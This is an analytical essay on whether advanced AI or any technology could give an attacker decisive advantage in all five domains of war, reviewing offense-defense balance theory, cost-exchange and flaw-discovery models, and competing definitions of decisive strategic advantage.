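# Technologies that could give an attacker decisive advantage in every domain of war

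## The question and the military terms it needs

A military technology would give an attacker decisive advantage in every domain of war if it let a state beat an opponent on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and leave that opponent unable to resist or hit back. Since at least 1945, when the United States dropped the first nuclear bombs, strategists have argued about whether any weapon can do this. The argument has revived because several prominent writers on artificial intelligence expect advanced AI to produce such a weapon.

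Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest version of the claim. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that a couple of years' lead in superintelligence would mean complete dominance over everyone without it, including nuclear-armed rivals. He calls the advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" in a heading, but in the text beneath it he writes only that it "seems likely" the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces pre-emptively.

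A year later, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, made a more hedged claim. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), said that AI may lead to a "superweapon" and distinguished two grades of it. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most ways, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" on power would also have overturned the nuclear balance, leaving its rivals subject to its will.

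Jim Mitre, a vice president at the research organization RAND, brought the claim to the US Senate in March 2025, when he testified to the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel. The first problem he listed in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) was the sudden emergence of a "wonder weapon", a capability that gives whoever gets it first a decisive military advantage. His example was an AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefenses that its owner could disable the enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre urged the government to look for routes to such a weapon and to prepare plans in case China got ahead. The Washington Times (2025) reported this as a warning from RAND, although the written testimony carries a note that the opinions are Mitre's own.

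The phrase predates Mitre (German propagandists promised *Wunderwaffen* during the Second World War), and he uses it fairly narrowly. For him, a wonder weapon arrives suddenly and has one owner. He treats as a separate problem the possibility that AI shifts the balance of power gradually, as several militaries adopt it at scale. According to a Pentagon research program's summary of a talk he gave in June 2025 (SMA, 2025), a wonder weapon might also be a tool that accurately predicts how complex situations will turn out. No tool of either kind existed at the time.

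### What superintelligence means here

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". An example would be a single system that was far better than the best engineers at designing aircraft, the best lawyers at law, and the best generals at planning a campaign. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

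Mitre spoke of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a system with at least human-level ability across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. He asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones. His wonder weapon would require less capable AI than Aschenbrenner's. He also claims less for it, saying it could upset the military balance in key theaters, which falls short of dominating the world.

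Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, and Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers who compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. AGI and superintelligence are not themselves weapons, so the claim has two steps. The AI has to invent something, and the invention has to defeat whatever defenses an opponent can use against it. Much of the writing on the subject concentrates on how clever the AI would be, which matters mostly for the first step. The second step depends on weapons and defenses, which people were studying long before computers existed.

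Not everyone who expects powerful AI expects this result. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance doctrine" holds that the first actor with superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. People who hold the "extinction doctrine" agree about how powerful the technology would be but doubt that any state would stay in control of it. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work, but not to yield a military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others. According to the paper, many experts hedge between the camps.

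The belief can do damage even if it is false. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, argue that an all-out race for AGI poses serious risks to the United States, and that such a race is driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage over its rivals. Mitre similarly told the Senate that governments' beliefs about a first-mover advantage may come to matter as much as the technology. A government that expects to lose everything once its rival succeeds has a reason to attack before then.

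### The five domains

A domain is one of the settings in which armed forces operate. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future methods of fighting, lists five: maritime, land, air, space and cyberspace. In practice, space means satellites, which carry communications, provide positioning and photograph the ground. Cyberspace means computer networks and the data on them.

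The list is not quite universal. The Multinational Capability Development Campaign's *Multi-Domain Multinational Understanding* (2022), a joint study by Western militaries and their partners, lists the domains that 17 countries and organizations recognize. Ten of them, including NATO and the United States, have the standard five. France and Switzerland add both the electromagnetic spectrum (radio, radar and the jamming of them) and information; South Korea adds only the spectrum, and Austria only information. Poland and Spain add a "cognitive" domain, roughly the minds of the people involved, and Spain merges air and space into one. Britain combines cyber and electromagnetic activity. The lists differ partly because some domains are hard to define. *Defining the ‘Domain’ in Multi-Domain*, from the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre, points out that officers understand land,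 sea, air and space well enough that joint doctrine does not define them, whereas cyberspace, information and the spectrum are much harder to bound. The choice of list makes little difference when judging a weapon, because a technology that jams every radio on a battlefield is a problem for armies, ships and aircraft whether or not the spectrum counts as a domain.

Forces in one domain depend on forces in the others. An army, for example, needs aircraft to keep enemy aircraft away, ships and transport planes to bring supplies, satellites to determine its position, and networks to carry its orders. The US Army acknowledges in its field manual, quoted by Breaking Defense, that its units rely continuously on space and cyberspace capabilities "that they do not control". In the foreword to *FM 3-0*, the Army also acknowledges that it has used such capabilities for more than two decades, but never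 against an opponent able to contest them effectively.

Russia's army had that experience in February 2026. Both sides in Ukraine relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. SpaceX does not offer it in Russia, but some Russian frontline units had obtained it anyway and used it to receive orders and coordinate attacks (Hancock 2026, *Ukraine Advances in Zaporizhzhia After Russian Troops Lose Starlink Access*). At the request of Ukraine's defense minister, SpaceX then shut off every terminal in the country that was not on an approved list. The Star's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) dates the shutoff to 1 February, while OSW (2026), a research center in Warsaw, dates it to 5 February. For several days the Russians had to rely mostly on older means of communication. Ukrainian forces gained ground in the Zaporizhzhia region, a senior NATO official told Hancock's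 newspaper.

The Star cautioned that it was too early to judge the effect. According to OSW, an adviser to Ukraine's defense ministry was already reporting mass deliveries of replacement terminals to the Russian front by 9 February. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* judged that the cut-off had weakened Russia's long-range strikes on Ukrainian supply lines but was unlikely to stop the campaign, partly because Russian units had been building other ways to control their drones since late 2025. Losing a satellite service therefore affected Russian soldiers on the ground within days, but it hurt them less than the number of things they used Starlink for would suggest, and they started to repair the damage in little more than a week.

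Because of this dependence, a weapon might not have to work in all five domains. If every force in every domain needs the same satellites or networks, an attacker who could permanently destroy those would affect all of the forces at once. But in *FM 3-0* (2022), the U.S. Army argues that conflicts usually end on land, because people live and make their political decisions there. The Army has an interest in saying this, but its reasoning is good. Even if a weapon works in orbit or on computers, someone on the ground still has to give in.

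### Strikes, deterrence and compellence

Most of the vocabulary for arguing about decisive weapons comes from the Cold War. In a *first strike*, one state fires missiles at its rival's forces, such as airfields and missile silos, before the rival has launched anything, hoping to leave it unable to fire back. A *second strike* is the rival's retaliation with the weapons that survive, such as missiles on submarines at sea. Under mutual assured destruction, both sides know that enough would survive for a devastating second strike, so neither gains by going first. Cold War writers used "splendid" for an imagined first strike that left the rival unable to retaliate, and Mitre borrowed the word when he told the Senate about a "splendid first cyber strike".

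An attack is *counterforce* if it is aimed at the enemy's weapons, as the missiles in the example were. The same missiles fired at the rival's cities and factories would not have been counterforce. A counterforce attack doesn't have to use nuclear weapons. For example, Aschenbrenner imagines swarms of mouse-sized drones that slip across a border and sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces.

*Deterrence* means discouraging an attack before it happens, and a state can do it in two ways. Deterrence *by denial* makes an attack look likely to fail. For example, a country can line its beaches with mines and anti-ship missiles so that an invasion fleet would probably never get ashore. In deterrence *by punishment*, a state threatens to inflict unbearable harm on the attacker in return, even if the attack succeeds. The American policy of "massive retaliation" in the 1950s was an example. According to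 *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, the United States did not want to match the larger Soviet army man for man and relied instead on its lead in nuclear weapons and bombers to counter those numbers.

An attacker looking for a decisive weapon has to overcome both kinds of deterrence. Breaking through the defenses is of little use if the victim can still destroy the attacker's cities. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues list a missile shield good enough to stop any retaliation as a possible superweapon. Although the shield is defensive, a state that had one could attack without fear of punishment.

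*Compellence* is the use of threats or force to make an opponent change what it is already doing, whereas deterrence is meant only to keep it from acting. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days until the government in Belgrade agreed to pull its forces out of Kosovo. Compelling is generally harder than deterring because the target has to back down visibly. Some believers in the dominance doctrine have compellence in mind. Amadori and colleagues describe a scenario in which the first state with superintelligence forces all other AI programs to stop by attacking them or threatening to. The threat can work only if other governments believe it, and they may doubt a weapon that nobody has seen used.

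### Two questions

People who argue about AI and military dominance tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether any technology, including nuclear weapons, has ever given an attacker decisive advantage in all five domains of war. The second is what properties a technology would need to do that.

Aschenbrenner supports his forecast with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed much of the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors among the Aztecs. Neither Iraq nor the Aztecs could threaten to destroy the attacker's homeland, so it is unclear how well either case applies to a war between nuclear powers. Skeptics can also rely too much on history. A survey of every weapon in use in 1944 would have found nothing like the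 atomic bomb, but that would not have shown that nobody would build one.

We can work out what the requirements are even if no weapon in history has met them. We can also use them to examine a proposal such as Mitre's cyber weapon before anyone has built it, by asking which requirements it would meet and what would have to be true for it to meet the rest.

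## What offensive advantage means and how it is measured

A weapon that gave an attacker decisive advantage would have to help attackers more than defenders. Strategists discuss this as the offense-defense balance. Nearly everyone who writes about the balance agrees that it concerns how easy it is to attack compared with defending. They disagree about what "easy" means, and some doubt that a weapon has a balance of its own.

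### The definitions

The political scientist Robert Jervis set the terms of the modern debate in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He wrote that offense has the advantage when it is easier for a state to destroy its enemy's army and seize the enemy's land than to protect its own. He divided this into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the enemy's blow.

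Military analysts use the cost-exchange ratio, which is close to Jervis's question about money. It is what one side must spend to counter one more enemy weapon, divided by what that weapon cost the enemy. If it takes $3 million of interceptors to stop a $1 million missile, the ratio is 3, and the side with the missiles can keep adding them more cheaply than its rival can stop them.

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, defines the offense-defense balance by the ease of conquest. He uses "offense" to mean taking and holding territory, so a raid that destroys a bridge and withdraws does not count. He suggests measuring the balance by the probability that a determined aggressor would conquer a country with comparable resources, or by how large an advantage in resources the aggressor would need to reach a fixed probability of conquest, say 50 percent. Van Evera admits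 in a footnote that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he uses "offense dominant" to mean only that conquest was easier than usual.

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This is the most convenient definition for judging a technology, because it gives a number that an invention can change.

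Suppose a country spends $100 billion on its defenses, and a neighbor would have to spend $250 billion to conquer it. The ratio of attack cost to defense cost is 2.5. Then someone invents a vehicle that crosses minefields safely, and the neighbor needs only $150 billion. The invention favors offense because it lowers the ratio to 1.5. But attacking still costs 50% more than defending, and a neighbor with the same budget as its victim would still fail. Attack becomes cheaper than defense only when the ratio drops below 1. People who say that a weapon "favors the offense" often mean that it lowers the ratio, but their readers think they mean that the ratio is below 1.

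In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), Jack Levy found that writers had used the term "offensive/defensive balance" for several different things: how easily armies could take territory, whether a weapon was better suited to attacking, how much attackers had to spend compared with defenders, and whether striking first brought an advantage. He thought the concept had become too vague to support a theory, because a conclusion that follows from one meaning may not follow from another. For example, an exposed missile base gives a rival a strong reason to strike first, but the missiles that destroy it cannot occupy territory.

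Levy's complaint still applies. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, lists much the same variety of definitions. It adds that writers also disagree about whether the balance depends on technology alone or also on doctrine and geography, and whether it describes single campaigns or whole wars.

One remedy is to specify the kind of attack each time. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) does this by defining a balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. The same two countries can then have one balance for seizing a capital, another for sinking a fleet and another for shutting down a power grid. This is especially useful for nuclear-armed states. Jervis, Van Evera, and Glaser and Kaufmann all wrote mainly about taking territory, but an attacker that wants to prevent nuclear retaliation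 has to deal with submarines and missile silos first.

### Power, monopoly and striking first

A state without any offensive advantage can still win by attacking if it is rich enough. The balance describes how much an attack costs, which is separate from the attacker's power, meaning how much it can spend. In the example above, a neighbor four times as rich as its victim could have afforded the 250 and won before anyone invented the minefield vehicle.

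Having a monopoly on a weapon is also different from having an offensive advantage. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991, Aschenbrenner's main historical example, had weapons that Iraq lacked. Its victory is poor evidence that the same weapons would favor the attacker if both armies had them. A weapon favors offense if attacking takes fewer resources than before even when both sides have it. This may be bad for the inventor, since the rival can also attack more easily. Otherwise, the inventor's advantage will end when the rival copies the weapon. Most claims about superintelligence and war describe a monopoly, so a separate argument is needed to show that the resulting weapons would favor offense.

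Striking first can also be an advantage when conquest is difficult. If two countries park their aircraft in the open, whichever bombs first may destroy the other's air force and still be unable to take its territory. Glaser and Kaufmann argued that this first-strike advantage should be treated as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them. But its value can depend on how difficult conquest is. In an example from Van Evera, a surprise attack turns a 1-to-2 disadvantage in forces into a 2-to-1 advantage. This decides the war if conquest requires only 1.5 to 1, but if conquest requires 3 to 1, it gains little for the attacker, who still cannot win.

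Bressler and colleagues treat attacking and striking first as the same thing in their model. They count France as the attacker in 1806, for instance, because Napoleon invaded, although Prussia had declared war. Under this definition, they find that extra weapons improve a state's chances most when offense and defense are evenly balanced. As the balance shifts toward offense, having the larger force matters less and attacking first matters more. This is plausible for a sudden disarming strike but less so for a long invasion, where the advantage of moving first may be gone after a few weeks.

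Even an attack that is certain to succeed may not be worth making. In a model by Bressler and colleagues, a state should refuse a guaranteed victory if the war would cost more than the sum of half the value of what the two states are disputing, the discounted value of ruling the loser, and the discounted value of no longer having to arm against it. Only half the disputed value counts because the state would get the other half in peace. Bressler and colleagues call this threshold the Pyrrhic victory condition, and suggest that nuclear weapons or devastating conventional ones could cause it to be met. Such weapons could deter a war without making the attack any less likely to succeed.

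### What happens when both sides spend more

Expressing the balance between attack and defense as a single ratio assumes that the ratio is the same at every level of spending. Sean Lynn-Jones gave the example of a state that must spend $3 million to beat a rival that has spent $1 million, and called the balance 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this implies $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. But the ratio may change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border does very little because an invader can walk around it, so extending it along the whole border much more than doubles its value.

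To allow for this, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, a tool that economists developed to study competition. It takes what the attacker invests, A, and what the defender invests, D, and gives the success that the attacker can expect:

E[S] = F(A, D)

S can be the area of land taken, its economic value, or just 1 for success and 0 for failure. The investments can be measured in dollars, in armored divisions, or by how much the spending hurts the country. We can then use the function to find what the attacker needs for a given level of success, or how well it does at a given ratio of spending. To measure what the attacker needs, Garfinkel and Dafoe divide D by the smallest A that achieves that level of success. This is the inverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's fraction, so a larger number means an easier attack. In the example with the minefield vehicle, it rises from 0.4 (100 divided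 by 250) to 0.67 (100 divided by 150).

Their model of a ground invasion shows what can happen as armies grow. The attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. Only so many troops can fit at one point before they get in each other's way, and we can call that number one unit. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker fills as many points as it can. To break through at a point, it needs more than twice as many troops there as the defender, and the force that gets through equals the attackers at that point minus twice the defenders.

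If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, and 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units get through, and with four each, the amount falls back to 0.8. With five each, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit of attackers that a point has room for. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term offensive-then-defensive scaling for this pattern, in which growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and then the defender.

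The early gain appears when we count the size of the force that gets through, but not when we count its share of the attacking force. In this example the share falls from 80 percent with one unit each to 60, 40, 20 and then zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe count size because a larger force can capture more land and attack more of the remaining defenders from behind. That seems right for an invasion, where 80 soldiers getting through out of 100 would achieve nothing, but 60,000 out of 100,000 may take a province.

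The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that every point on the front is alike, that no reinforcements arrive during the fighting, and that each side's losses grow in proportion to the size of the other's force. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable changes to these assumptions do not remove the effect, and an older model with several dozen parameters, by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, shows the same pattern. The historical support is looser. It consists of reasonable guesses about how campaigns would have gone with more resources, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of actual wars. France did not extend its Maginot Line of fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and the German army took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe infer that the defenders would probably have done better if both sides had had twice the resources. They also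 discuss the Normandy landings of 1944, when the Allies used deception to make Germany spread its troops along the coast. The landing forces were already getting congested on Sword Beach, so more troops on both sides might have helped Germany more.

The same pattern should appear in other kinds of conflict if four conditions hold. First, any point the defender covers fully is safe. Second, the defender can cover every point if it spends enough. Third, lower spending leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit. Fourth, the attack as a whole achieves something if and only if it succeeds at one or more points.

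Missile attacks on a ship probably fail the condition about covering every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe borrow a standard model in which each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. If the attacker fires A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, spread evenly among them, the expected number of hits is:

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

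Suppose interceptors work 90 percent of the time and every surviving missile hits. Ten missiles against ten interceptors then produce one expected hit, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. To reduce that to one, the defender needs 200 interceptors against the hundred missiles. In principle, a defender could fill the sky with enough interceptors to stop every missile, but they would start to interfere with each other long before that. Growth on both sides therefore seems to favor the attacker at any practical scale. For swarms of armed drones fighting other drones, Garfinkel and Dafoe think a shift toward defense as numbers grow is plausible but far from certain, because drones can hover, coordinate and engage several targets in a row.

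These models matter for the claims about AI because much of what AI and robotics offer is quantity, such as more drones or more programmers looking for flaws. If both sides get more of the same, and the four conditions hold, the defender eventually benefits. To avoid this, an attacker could grow while its rival does not, but that monopoly lasts only until the rival catches up. It could also find a weapon that works even against a fully covered point, or open new points to attack. In the invasion model with five units each, nothing gets through a front of ten points. If the attacker learns to land troops at ten more, the same defenders are spread over twenty points, and half the attacking force gets through.

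### Fifty software flaws

A cyberattack targets flaws in software rather than points on a front. A zero-day is a flaw known to an attacker but not to the software's developers or users. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, exploited four zero-days in Windows.

Eric Rescorla, a computer security researcher, argued in 2005 that defenders gain little by searching for flaws, because they are unlikely to find the same ones as the attackers. The model in Garfinkel and Dafoe agrees with him as long as both sides find few. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds D, then the attacker can expect to end up with this many zero-days:

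A × (N − D) / N

If a system has ten flaws and both sides put equal effort into finding them, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days (flaws the defender hasn't found) when each side finds one flaw. The expected number peaks at 2.5 when each finds five and falls to zero when each finds all ten.

A simplified example shows how thorough the defender has to be. Suppose a system has 50 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^50. This assumes that each side's findings are independent of the other's and that finding one flaw doesn't change the chance of finding another.

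| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected number of flaws only the attacker has | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10% | 4.5 | over 99% |
| 50% | 12.5 | over 99% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% |

Better tools for finding flaws bring the defender no visible benefit until they find nearly all of them, and the share they must find depends on the size of the system. If both sides go from finding 10 percent of the flaws to finding 90 percent, the attacker's chance of holding one that the defender has missed stays at about 99 percent. In a system with 5,000 flaws, that chance would still be above 99 percent if each side found 99.9 percent of them. The defender would have to find about 99.999 percent to bring it down to 5 percent.

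A more capable attacker gains little against a thorough defender. In the earlier example of 50 flaws and a defender who finds 99 percent of them, an attacker that improves from finding 99 percent to finding all of them raises its chance of success by less than half a percentage point. At that stage, the attacker's chance depends on how many flaws the defender has missed.

The independence assumption probably overstates the attacker's chances. Two sides with similar tools will tend to find similar flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favors the defender. They suggest that highly optimized automatic tools might overlap more than human searchers do, so they call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They were writing in 2019, before AI systems did much of this work. An attack may also need several flaws at once. If each side finds 10 percent of 50 flaws, the attacker's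 chance of success falls from over 99 percent when the attack needs one flaw to about 67 percent when it needs four, as Stuxnet did.

Other simplifications overstate the defender's chances. The calculation treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, although someone still has to write a fix and every user has to install it. It also ignores the new flaws that programmers add whenever they change the software. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defense would have a decisive advantage in the long run if defenders could find the large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared. By the arithmetic above, "large majority" may have to mean nearly all, at least if the attacker needs only one flaw.

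### Whether weapons have a balance at all

So far, this section has treated the balance between offense and defense as something a technology can shift. Critics object that weapons have no fixed balance, because results depend on how skillfully people use them, where they fight and what they want.

In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), Keir Lieber tested the narrow version of the theory, which considers only technology. That version's usual rules of thumb are that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Lieber compared these rules with the record of railroads, artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons, and found them a poor guide. Railroads, for example, increased mobility but mostly helped defenders, who could rush troops to a threatened spot on their own tracks while invaders had to advance beyond theirs.

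Bressler and colleagues defend the concept, but their examples support the same conclusion. In 1940 both Germany and France had tanks. Germany put nearly all of its armor into ten independent divisions that could race ahead of the infantry, while France tied more of its tanks to the infantry's pace, so tanks helped a German attack more than they would have helped a French one. (Biddle's own theory centers on how armies employ their forces.) Napoleon's armies moved fast through Austria and Prussia because they could live off rich farmland. In poorer Russia he had to bring long supply columns, and he couldn't force the quick, decisive battle he wanted.

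The effects of threats are just as unpredictable. The Mongol ruler Hulagu Khan threatened to massacre anyone who resisted him, which sometimes brought surrender without a fight. But when he sent such a threat to the Mamluk sultan of Egypt in 1260, the sultan's soldiers concluded that they would die if they lost, fought exceptionally hard, and destroyed the Mongol force at Ain Jalut.

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argued that the balance in cyberspace exists only between particular opponents with particular skills and goals. She therefore rejected as meaningless the claim, made by many officials and scholars, that cyberspace as a whole favors the attacker. An organization that manages its computers well costs more to attack than a careless one running the same software. Slayton also wanted to count what each side stood to gain, along with what it spent.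 By her estimate, Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than Iran spent on defending against it, so defense had the advantage on cost alone. But she also estimated that both sides valued what was at stake at about a hundred times what they spent, and a government in that position is unlikely to be deterred by an unfavorable cost ratio.

Defenders of the theory accept much of this and build it into the definition. Glaser and Kaufmann measure the balance between a particular pair of states, including their geography, and treat skill as a separate factor by assuming that both states use their forces as well as they can. Van Evera counts doctrine, geography, social structure and alliances as causes of the balance alongside technology. Bressler and colleagues include everything that affects an attacker's chance of success except the amount of arms.

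This answers the objection, but the more a definition includes, the less we can learn from it about any one weapon. If the balance covers everything except the size of the armies, then saying that an attacker won because the balance favored offense is nearly circular. Glaser and Kaufmann's version holds up better because it lets us keep the two states, their geography and the attacker's goal the same, assume competent commanders on both sides, and ask how much a new technology changes what the attacker must spend. The critics are right that the answer will differ from one pair of states to another. To beat every opponent, a weapon would therefore have to lower the cost of attacking an island, a continental power and a carefully run computer network alike. A claim about one named opponent is much less demanding and is easier to check.

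Judging before a war whether offense has the advantage is hard, and governments have often got it wrong. Van Evera thinks states believe offense is dominant more often than it is. Bressler and colleagues list six invasions that the attackers expected to be swift but that became years of attrition, from Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592 to Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. Counting troops does not settle the question either. By an old rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack, but French troops had that advantage in both men and artillery in the Second Battle of Champagne in 1915 and still failed to break through.

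The German chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, believed that the French had lost three men for every German in a battle before Verdun, though later historians put the ratio between three to two and two to one. At Verdun in 1916, he tried to exploit the advantage of defense by seizing high ground with few losses and letting the French attack him there. He expected five French casualties for every two German ones, but the battle lasted most of a year and both sides lost about the same number of men.

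## Criteria for a technology that is decisive in every domain

People who call a technology decisive "across all domains" may mean any of three things. The most literal is that it favors the attacker on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. They may also mean that using it to win in one domain decides the outcome in the other four. Or they may mean that it leads to new weapons for every domain without being a weapon itself, as the internal combustion engine led to tanks, bombers and submarines.

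Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in calling AI a general-purpose technology rather than a military capability in itself. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* likewise distinguishes superintelligence from single inventions such as stealth and hypersonic missiles.

A technology can fit one of these meanings and not the others. Suppose a defender has spent $20 billion in each of the five domains, and an attacker has a planning program that finds the weakest point in any defense. With the program, the attacker needs only $16 billion to win in any one domain, so the program favors attack in every domain. But winning in all five would cost $80 billion. An attacker with $50 billion could win in only three and would face intact forces in the other two.

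Suppose the attacker has a weapon that destroys satellites, and the defender's forces cannot navigate or communicate without them. The attacker then wins the war by spending $16 billion in space, even though the weapon hits nothing on land or at sea. If the defender has kept its paper maps and long-range radios, the attacker wins only in space for the same $16 billion.

A general-purpose technology could improve weapons in every domain without favoring the attacker in any of them. If both sides had a design tool that improved all weapons equally, for example, the defender's mines and interceptors would improve along with the attacker's tanks and missiles.

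### What "decisive" means

The nearest thing to an accepted standard is *decisive strategic advantage*, which Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". The result would be a *singleton*, which he had defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom suggested that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up.

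In the newsletter essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale finds Bostrom's definition too broad to test and proposes a narrower one. Under this definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can, acting alone, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues its own development, and if it plausibly has the political will to do so. Pimpale reasons that such an actor would eventually dominate the world anyway.

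This definition requires less than Bostrom's in one respect, because a state that could wreck any foreign laboratory threatening to overtake it would qualify without governing anyone. The actor may not even need a new weapon. In Pimpale's example, a treaty pools AI development in one international project and punishes any country that defects, which would give the project's leaders a decisive strategic advantage without a war. The definition is more useful for thinking about who might end up in charge than for judging weapons.

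Other definitions are stricter. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) borrow a definition from a forthcoming work by Coates, which requires the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. They report that Coates thinks even sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to provide this.

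The definitions also differ on whether a decisive advantage must come at little cost to the state that holds it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney defines a decisive advantage as a negligible chance of failing to achieve one's objectives against any adversary. He calls the ability to achieve them at negligible cost an "overwhelming strategic advantage". Amadori and colleagues make low cost part of the meaning of "decisive", since their leading state neutralizes its rivals at little or no cost to itself. A state that was certain to win a war but would lose two cities in it would therefore have a decisive advantage, though not an overwhelming one, under Delaney's definition, but not a decisive advantage under Amadori and colleagues'.

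All these definitions require dominance over everyone at once, so a technology could be decisive in every domain against one particular opponent and still not meet them.

### Whether willingness counts

Bostrom separated the ability to dominate the world from the willingness to do it. Pimpale objects that a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count as an advantage. Pimpale's example is a pathogen that kills 99 percent of humanity and spares a select few who are immune. A terrorist group might find that acceptable but a democratic government would not, so by Pimpale's definition only the group would have a decisive strategic advantage, even if both had the same pathogen.

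Pimpale is right about threats, since a government gains nothing by threatening to release the pathogen if everyone knows it never will. But willingness can change much faster than weapons. Patell and Guest, who study how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them, point out that a government's intentions shift when new people take office or the old ones change their minds. Rivals may also expect a government to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. If willingness were part of the definition, an election could create or end a decisive strategic advantage without any change in weapons.

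Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) distinguishes destructive acts that would tempt a wide range of normally motivated actors from those that appeal only to people with very unusual values. A government might launch a first strike out of an ordinary motive, such as fear of being struck itself, but releasing a doomsday pathogen would take an extraordinary motive.

So we can ask whether an ordinary government, which wants to survive and keep what it has, could gain by using the technology. The pathogen fails this test no matter who is in office. A group that wants most of humanity dead could gain by using it, so the answer still depends on the holder's aims, but no longer on the holder's mood. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argues that people with different values and philosophical views will disagree about which advantages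 are decisive. That seems right for hard cases, such as a weapon that would kill a million people to prevent a larger war, but few governments would disagree about the pathogen.

### The six criteria

There is no standard list of requirements for a decisive technology. The six criteria used here combine requirements that different writers have stated for different purposes. Most of those writers were thinking about AI, not the history of weapons. The criteria overlap somewhat.

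*Breadth* means that the technology works in every domain, or that success with it in one domain decides the outcome in the others. Otherwise, an opponent who has lost in one domain can keep fighting in the rest. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* requires that the holder be able to counter every possible move, which implies breadth because an opponent could move the fight to another domain. Suppose a cheap weapon could reliably sink any ship or submarine, harmed nothing else, and had no counter for decades. It could end a war against an island that imports its food and keeps all its missiles at sea. A continental power with an army and missile silos would lose the ability to resist at sea but could keep fighting with its other forces. Introducing new weapons in every domain is not enough for breadth, since those weapons may all fail.

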